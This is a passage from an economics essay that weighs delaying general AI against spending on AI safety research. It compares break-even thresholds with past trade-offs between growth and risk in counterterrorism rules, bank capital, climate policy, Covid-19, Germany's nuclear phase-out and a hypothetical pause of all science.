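The correction matters much less to someone who expects a higher risk. With a ten-year period, raising the initial risk tenfold exactly offsets the missing factor of ten. If the initial risk is 10 percent, the median answer in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the best choice in the model is therefore to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 20 percent. At the value of 240, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 1.2 percent.

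The next table uses the corrected model to compare safety spending with delay, assuming an initial risk of 10 percent and Jones's values for φ and ξ. The third column shows the share of the risk that a delay must remove to break even, and the last column shows the share that safety spending would remove at the same cost to people. A year's GDP counts as a year of consumption.

| Delay | Cost in years of consumption | Share to remove to break even | Share the same money would remove |
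| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year, output 1% higher | 0.005 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1 year, output 7% higher | 0.035 | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| 1 year, Sytsma's median | 0.6 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 1 year, 10% growth | 1.6 | 6.6% | 33% |
| 10 years, 10% growth | 14 | 58% | 50% at most |

In the first four rows, spending the cost of the delay on safety research would remove at least five times as much risk as the delay must remove to break even. Suppose a one-year delay at Sytsma's median cost removed 5 percent of the risk. That is twice what it needs to break even, but spending the same amount on safety research would remove 17 percent, so the delay would be the better choice only if it removed more than that. The ten-year delay costs more than the whole economy produces in a decade, so spending that much is impossible. That delay is worth its cost only if it removes risks that spending on safety research could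 not.

Nobody has measured φ or ξ. If spending a year's GDP removed a fifth of the removable risk rather than half, the 17 percent would fall to about 6 percent.

Money also may not be able to replace time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab that moves from spending 5 percent of its computing power on safety research to spending all of it learns only 2.7 times as fast. Half of normal learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. These assumptions are illustrative, but they fit what is known about many kinds of research, in which some experiments take a fixed amount of time. If they are roughly right, a lab that needed a year's worth of learning before launch would still have to wait a little over four months, even with twenty times the resources.

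Delay and safety spending also depend on each other. Researchers cannot spend 10 percent of GDP on safety within a few months, so a short delay might give a large budget time to work. They might learn very little from even a long delay if they had no budget. Jones lists slowing down to invest in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research, among the possible ways to reduce the risk. On that view, the cost of a delay is one part of the safety budget. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years happens to cost almost exactly as much as a one-year delay of AI that would bring 10 percent growth.

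Growiec and Prettner compare futures in which AI takes over and reach a similar conclusion, that today's spending on AI safety is massively insufficient. In their best case, the AI shares human goals and the economy grows at about the pace of computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Their conclusion holds even if extra income never stops adding to well-being, the case in which launching looks best.

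Their result is about how much safety is worth, not what money can achieve. Someone might be willing to give up a tenth of their income to remove a risk and still rightly refuse to spend it on a programme that doesn't work. Their model also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so the total danger could be higher than they assume and safety spending could be worth more.

The case for a smaller budget is much stronger than the case for 15.8 percent. In his slides, Jones argues that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is easy to justify. Ten years of that would cost each person about 0.03 years of consumption, one eighteenth of the loss from a one-year delay at Sytsma's median. To break even, the spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, or 1 in 7,000. Under Jones's values, it would cut an initial risk of 10 percent by about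 0.11 points, eight times the break-even reduction. It would cut an initial risk of 2 percent by 0.02 points, which still passes the test.

Jones also raises the idea of taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. The companies would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have too little reason to slow down or pay for safety. A tax would address both problems, since it would make large training runs more expensive and pay researchers to study the resulting models. It would also be easier to adjust than a ban, because a government could raise the rate if tests found new dangers and lower it if they did not.

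## How have other policies traded growth against catastrophe risk?

Governments have long had to decide how much income to give up for protection against disasters they cannot predict. US agencies have used break-even analysis for some of these decisions, mostly on terrorism. Economists have also compared lost income with reduced risk in banking, climate, pandemic, energy and research policy, and their results can be converted into the units used here. The author calculated any figures in this section that have no credited source.

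### Break-even analysis as an official method

US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a major rule before they issue it. Circular A-4, the guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when an agency cannot put a number on an important benefit. The agency works out how small the unmeasured benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. OMB revised the 2003 circular in 2023, but the government restored the 2003 version in January 2025.

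The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OMB's regulatory review office during President Obama's first term, is a leading advocate of break-even analysis. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he argues that agencies should use it when they lack the knowledge for a full comparison of costs and benefits. He finds it most helpful when an agency can at least say that a benefit is above or below some amount. For example, the value of a life, then about $9 million, can be an upper limit for harms less serious than death, so a rule fails if it would break even only by preventing nonfatal injuries worth $20 million each. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he concedes that break-even analysis falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis because important variables are missing.

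Counterterrorism rules are the closest match to AI policy, since nobody knows the probability of an attack. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a plan to require travel documents from people entering the US by land from other countries in the Americas. They used an insurance-industry model that assigns a probability and a loss to each of thousands of possible attacks, and estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how one values casualties. To break even, the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7 to 13 percent, implying a cost of about $350 million a year.

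This threshold is a share of the initial risk, not a number of percentage points, so it depends on how large that risk is. Halving the expected loss doubles the threshold to between 14 and 26 percent, and doubling the loss cuts it to between 3.5 and 6.6 percent. The model leaves out losses that commercial insurance does not normally cover, such as damage to government buildings and deaths of people who were not at work, and including them would lower the threshold. LaTourrette and Willis point out that a break-even figure is what a rule needs to achieve, not a prediction of what it will achieve.

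According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the government's analysis of the final rule, which covered both land and sea travel, put the cost at $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion over 14 years, depending on the discount rate. This analysis also lacked an estimate of the security benefits, which the agencies said they could not readily quantify, so they ran a break-even analysis instead.

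Some analyses use one imagined attack in place of the overall risk, so their result depends on which attack they choose. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) calculated that US security spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day like the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing to break even. An article in Nieman Watchdog gives the inputs as $75 billion a year of added spending and a loss of $100 million per attack. Dividing the two gives 750 attacks a year, but the published figure is 1,667, which fits an assumption that the spending stops 45 percent of attacks. Under the same assumption, if each attack cost $200 billion, roughly the loss on 11 September 2001, the spending would break even if it faced one attack every 14 months.

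LaTourrette and Willis prefer a model of the overall risk partly because terrorists can change their plans. A rule that protects one kind of target may shift attacks to others, so counting only the attacks it prevents on that target would exaggerate its benefit. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios in its rule for large aircraft, according to a review by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

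*The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* reports that many security rules have largely escaped the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules. Another Mercatus Center review criticises the TSA's rule on airport body scanners for omitting both an estimate of the benefits and a break-even figure, and for relying on anecdotes and classified reports. With a break-even figure, the public would at least have known how many attacks the scanners had to stop to justify their cost.

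Experts at a 2011 workshop that RAND helped run for US Customs and Border Protection thought that a full cost-benefit analysis of terrorism rules was probably neither attainable nor desirable. They recommended break-even analysis, which describes the conditions under which a rule's benefits would cover its costs. They also wanted agencies to explain how each action would achieve its intended result, and to introduce rules through pilot programmes that produce evidence.

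The main critic is the Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, he notes that agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they know too little to estimate a risk, and he doubts that they can then set reliable upper and lower limits on it. They may also ignore unlikely disasters, as officials did before the 2001 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the flooding of New Orleans. Farber's reasons for this include groupthink, optimism, and a tendency to give large future losses too little weight against smaller immediate ones.

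He also warns that a benefit that will probably fall below the break-even figure may still have a small chance of being far above it, which applies directly to delaying AI. Suppose a year's delay has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of cutting the risk by 10 percentage points. The average reduction is 0.5 points, twice the break-even figure of 0.25 points at Sytsma's median cost. Someone who asks only whether the delay will probably beat the break-even figure would wrongly reject it.

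Farber also objects to how much weight Sunstein gives break-even analysis. OMB treats it as one aid to a decision, while Sunstein would use it to decide nearly every case where uncertainty prevents a full analysis. Farber thinks the simple benchmarks may look more reliable than they are. He suggests considering formal methods for choosing under uncertainty, or a plain description of the risks combined with guidance from the law. His objection is fair when break-even analysis is used as a decision rule, but it applies less when the analysis is used to identify which missing fact matters most.

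### Bank capital

Bank capital is the money a bank's owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Requiring more capital makes banks safer, but it may also make loans more expensive and reduce output.

In 2010, after the global financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, estimated this trade-off for bank capital. Banking crises had happened about once every 20 to 25 years in each country. The median estimate of the total loss from a crisis was 63 percent of a year's output, counting some lasting damage, or 19 percent if the economy eventually recovered fully. Raising banks' capital ratios by one percentage point would lower output by about 0.09 percent.

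The break-even fall in the yearly chance of a crisis is therefore 0.09 / 63, or 0.14 percentage points. If crises do no lasting damage, it is 0.09 / 19, or 0.47 points. The table compares these thresholds with the committee's estimates of how much each extra point of capital would reduce that chance.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Fall from the previous row, in points | Worth it if a crisis costs 63%? | Worth it if it costs 19%? |
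| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 4.6% | | | |
| 8% | 3.0% | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 9% | 1.9% | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.4 | yes | no |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.2 | yes | no |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.1 | no | no |

The best capital ratio is 13 percent assuming the larger loss and 10 percent assuming the smaller one. Each extra point of capital has to reduce risk enough to justify the lost growth, as does each extra year of AI delay.

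Banks expected much higher costs. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, forecast in 2010 that the planned reforms would lower output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3 percent over five years. The regulators settled on a 7 percent requirement for common equity, the safest form of capital, plus an extra requirement for the largest banks.

Later studies mostly recommended higher bank capital ratios. Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano found in 2013 that the best ratio was about 20 percent. Bank of England economists gave a range of 10 to 14 percent in 2015, partly because they expected new rules for winding up failed banks to make crises rarer and less costly. In 2016, economists at the International Monetary Fund calculated that 15 to 23 percent would have been enough to absorb losses in most past crises in rich countries. A Federal Reserve study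 from 2017 gave a range of 13 to 26 percent.

Even with a long record of crises, the estimates differ by more than a factor of two. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, Coates studied six financial rules, including these capital requirements, and concluded that economists could only "guesstimate" their costs and benefits. Part of the problem is that capital ratios do not capture every danger. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, its last published ratio was about 14 percent, twice the basic requirement, but customers had withdrawn their money because they no longer trusted the bank.

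The disagreement over the best ratio did not prevent a useful decision. By the committee's estimate, raising capital from 7 to 8 percent lowers yearly risk by 1.6 percentage points. The increase needs to lower it by only 0.14 to 0.47 points to break even, so it would still be justified if the committee's estimate were three times too high.

### Climate change

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, estimated that climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, forever. Counting more of the risks raised the figure to 20 percent or more. It estimated that limiting greenhouse gases enough to avoid the worst effects would cost about 1 percent of output a year by 2050. By these estimates, emission cuts break even if they prevent a fifth of the smaller loss or a twentieth of the larger one. Stern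 doubled his cost estimate to 2 percent in 2008 because the climate was changing faster than he had expected.

The economist William Nordhaus concluded that the world should cut emissions much less than Stern's assumptions imply. In the 2007 version of his model, the best policy costs $2.2 trillion in present value, about 0.1 percent of the world's future income, and prevents $5.2 trillion of damage. Under that policy, the world warms by about 2.6 degrees Celsius by 2100. Those deeper cuts would cost about $28 trillion in the same model and prevent only $14 trillion of damage.

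Most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus comes from their discount rates. Stern discounted future consumption at about 1.4 percent a year, while Nordhaus used a rate that averaged about 4 percent over the century. Damage worth $100 in a hundred years counts as about $25 today at Stern's rate and about $2 at Nordhaus's.

Stern and Nordhaus also differed on curvature (γ), with Stern using 1 and Nordhaus using 2. A higher γ weakens the case for cutting emissions, because future people will probably be richer than we are and each dollar they lose to climate damage matters less. For the same reason, it strengthens the case for delaying AI. Someone who uses γ = 2 to argue for slow climate policy should therefore also count most of the income lost to an AI delay as nearly worthless, at least if general AI would bring very fast growth.

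Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that both calculations missed the most important consideration, the small chance of extreme warming. Drawing on 22 scientific studies, he estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7 degrees, and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 degrees. Economists have no evidence about damage at such temperatures. Nordhaus's formula, extended that far, implied that 12 degrees of warming would cost about a quarter of world output. Climate scientists calculated in 2010 that about that much warming would make the places where half of all people live too hot to survive outdoors.

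Weitzman then proved what he called the dismal theorem. If the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse, and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. People should then be willing to give up almost everything to remove even a small chance of disaster. Weitzman did not recommend this, but argued that the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on how one treats outcomes nobody has observed, and that economists should say so.

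Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The theorem implies that people should also spend nearly all their income on preventing asteroid strikes and other remote dangers, which nobody does. The infinite loss also depends on treating near-starvation as much worse than death. Jones's formula gives death a value of zero, so extinction causes a finite loss if only living people count. For AI, the stakes can be unlimited only if future generations count, as in Bostrom's argument for a delay of ten million years.

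Actual policy ended up between the two recommendations. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2 degrees, but their policies so far would lead to more warming than that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that meeting the 2-degree goal would lower world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 percent, not counting the damage avoided. The price of solar power fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, much faster than most modelers had assumed, so a cost forecast made before people start looking for substitutes can be far too high. Similarly, companies that could not get general AI would have a strong reason to improve their narrow tools, so the share forgone might fall.

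### Covid-19

In 2020, Hall, Jones and Klenow calculated the largest share of a year's consumption that people would give up to avoid all the deaths from Covid-19. Their method is close to the one used here. They assumed that the virus would kill 0.44 percent of the population and that each victim would lose about 14.5 years of life. At 6 years of consumption for each life-year, the expected loss is

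0.0044 × 14.5 × 6 = 0.38 years of consumption

People would give up less than 38 percent of their consumption, because each further cut does more harm than the last. With γ at 2, they would give up 1 − 1/1.38, or 28 percent. At the higher death rate of 0.81 percent that some early forecasts gave, they would give up 41 percent.

Jones later put the US death rate at about 0.3 percent, which implies that avoiding every death was worth a sacrifice of 21 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of a year's output and 1.3 million Americans still died, so 21 percent is the wrong benchmark for that loss. A loss of 4 percent breaks even if it prevents the deaths of about 0.05 percent of the population, or 160,000 people.

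The sacrifice almost certainly saved more than that. By the end of 2020, the virus had killed about 350,000 Americans, but only about a quarter of the population had caught it. Many of the others were then vaccinated before their first infection. If everyone had caught the virus in the first year, the death toll would have been several times as high. The calculation still leaves out costs that do not appear in output, such as lost schooling and months of isolation.

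Governments caused only part of the 4 percent loss. Goolsbee and Syverson, whom Jones cites for this figure, used mobile-phone data to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, and legal restrictions explained 7 percentage points of that. Most people stayed at home because they were afraid. They could see the danger from the virus in the daily death count and protect themselves by staying at home, which would not protect them from a misaligned AI. If AI looks safe until it causes a catastrophe, there would be no voluntary slowdown, and a delay would depend entirely on governments and companies.

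Some places also avoided most of the trade-off. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones compared countries and cities in 2020 and found that several, including South Korea and Norway, had both few deaths and small economic losses, while others did badly on both. New Zealand kept the virus out until it had vaccinated most adults, and had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. The delay worked because scientists were developing a vaccine in the meantime. A country that closed its borders for two years and then reopened without a vaccine would have incurred the same costs and only delayed most of the deaths.

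Jones cautions that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 percent was the right amount to spend. That spending is better evidence of what people will tolerate in an emergency than of what a careful planner would choose.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022 to remove the risk of a similar disaster in Germany. The last three closed in April 2023.

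Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of German output. The version published in 2022 lowered the annual cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, and concluded that policymakers could justify the phase-out only by greatly overestimating the probability or cost of an accident.

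If an accident would cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing the eight reactors breaks even only if it cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. By 2011, the world's reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.11 percent chance of a major accident each year, so someone would have to overestimate the risk by a factor of 14 to 38 for the phase-out to break even.

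The accident record may understate the danger, because Germany is densely populated and the wind carried most of the radioactive material from Fukushima out to sea. But an accident that cost ten times as much would still not justify the phase-out, even at the lowest estimate of its yearly cost. A better defence is that the policy encouraged investment in wind and solar power. In 2023, German coal plants produced less electricity than in any year since about 1960. But the reactors could have replaced more of that coal, so the phase-out still added to air pollution.

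Air pollution deaths caused by closing a reactor are much harder to notice than a nuclear accident, because death certificates don't list the closure as a cause, while an evacuated town is in the news for years. Delaying AI would have the same problem if general AI would otherwise have cured diseases, because patients who died in the meantime would not know that a cure had been possible.

### Pausing all science for a year

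Matt Clancy, an economist who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the calculation most similar to this one in 2023. Science raises incomes and lengthens lives, but it might enable someone to engineer a pandemic far worse than any natural one. Clancy asked whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. In his model, the pause delays both the benefits of research and the start of a more dangerous period, so people live through one less year of that period.

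He took his estimates of the danger from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the AI forecasts described earlier. When he set aside the possibility that a pandemic would end civilisation, he found that the returns to science were strongly positive, so a pause would do harm. When he included it, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much weight he gave future generations.

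A rough calculation with the base values used here gives the same pattern. Suppose the pause permanently lowers income by 0.25 percent. Each person then loses 0.1 years of consumption over 40 years, so the pause must reduce risk by 0.1 / 240, or 0.04 percentage points, to break even. The tournament's specialists gave a median chance of 1 percent that engineered germs would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. Spread over 78 years, these forecasts are 0.013 and 0.00013 percentage points a year. A pause that removes one year of this risk would not break even on either forecast.

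Counting a thousand years of future people raises the value at stake to 6,000 years of consumption. If income eventually catches up, the break-even risk reduction falls to 0.0017 percentage points. The pause then passes the break-even test by a factor of about 8 using the specialists' forecast, but fails it by a factor of 13 using the superforecasters'. Better estimates of the economic value of science would not change either result unless they differed greatly from 0.25 percent.

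The calculation so far leaves out medicine. If a year of research adds two weeks to the average life, a person who misses out on that year's research loses another 0.23 years of consumption, more than twice the lost income. The threshold then rises to 0.14 points when only living people count. Clancy's pause would also stop research that might protect people against engineered germs, such as work on faster vaccines, whereas a delay of general AI would leave narrow tools in use.

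The United States has paused a small part of science, though no government has paused all of it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It resumed funding in December 2017, after setting up a review process for such projects. A study it commissioned during the pause mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk. A targeted pause like this gives up almost no growth, so even a tiny reduction in catastrophe risk would be enough to break even. However, it is only possible when people can identify the dangerous research in advance.

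### How does an AI delay compare?

The table gives each policy's cost in years of consumption per person. The costs cover 40 years of the climate policy and of one extra percentage point of bank capital, but only the first decade of Germany's phase-out. Both ten-year AI delays give up half of the gain.

| Policy | Cost in years of consumption | Recorded frequency of the catastrophe | Did the forgone benefit also protect people? |
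| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more point of bank capital | 0.04 | a crisis every 20 to 25 years | hardly |
| Climate policy at 1% of output | 0.4 | none for extreme warming | partly, since richer people cope better |
| US response to Covid-19 | 0.04 | several pandemics a century | partly, through missed medical care |
| German nuclear phase-out | 0.01–0.03 | two major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | yes, through cleaner air |
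| One-year pause of all science | 0.1, or 0.33 with health | none | yes, through medicine |
| Ten-year AI delay, output 1% higher | 0.05 | none | probably little |
| One-year AI delay, Sytsma's median | 0.6 | none | yes, if general AI improves medicine |
| Ten-year AI delay, eight points of extra growth | 14 | none | yes, if general AI improves medicine |

A claim about risk can be tested if there is a record of how often the harm has happened. The German nuclear phase-out is the clearest failure among the five cases because two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years were enough to show that the danger was well below the threshold. For engineered pandemics, the specialists' forecast of extinction is 100 times the superforecasters'. For AI, the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration gave a risk about 170 times as high as the sceptics did. Unless the break-even figure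 falls outside the range between the two groups' estimates, the choice depends on which group is right, and there is no past record to test them against.

The danger from AI may also change faster than the danger from a virus or a reactor. Regulators could use banking crises from the 1980s to judge banks in 2010 because banks still failed for similar reasons. A record of safe chatbots would be much weaker evidence about a system that can do research and run companies. Smaller AI accidents will provide a record only of the failures that people survive and notice.

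The safety benefits a policy gives up matter more for AI than for bank capital rules, whose main cost is slightly more expensive loans. Lives lost could be the largest harm from delaying AI. In Germany, coal replaced nuclear reactors and was more dangerous, which suggests looking closely at what would replace general AI during a delay. Human researchers and narrow AI would be a much better substitute than coal was, though they might find cures more slowly than general AI would.

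If researchers use the time well, a delay also resembles the response to Covid-19 more than the nuclear phase-out. Closing a reactor early produces no knowledge that would make it safer to reopen. Social distancing in 2020 gave scientists time to finish the vaccines, so the world could return to normal at much lower risk. Safety research would have to lower the risk from AI in the same way, with the important difference that doctors could test the vaccines on volunteers before relying on them.

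The first five policies cost between hundredths of a year and just under half a year of consumption. Delaying AI would cost that little only if general AI would add little to output. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth. At that rate, a ten-year delay would cost 1.75 years of consumption, about four times as much as the climate policy. With eight extra points of growth, it would cost 35 times as much as the climate policy and 350 times as much as the US response to Covid-19. None of the five cases shows people giving up close to that much to avoid a catastrophe.

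That comparison may overstate how hard a delay would be to accept. In 2020, people lost jobs and income they already had, while in an AI delay they would miss gains they had never received, which people usually mind much less. If the delayed economy kept half of the eight points of extra growth, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent, incomes would still double in about 12 years.
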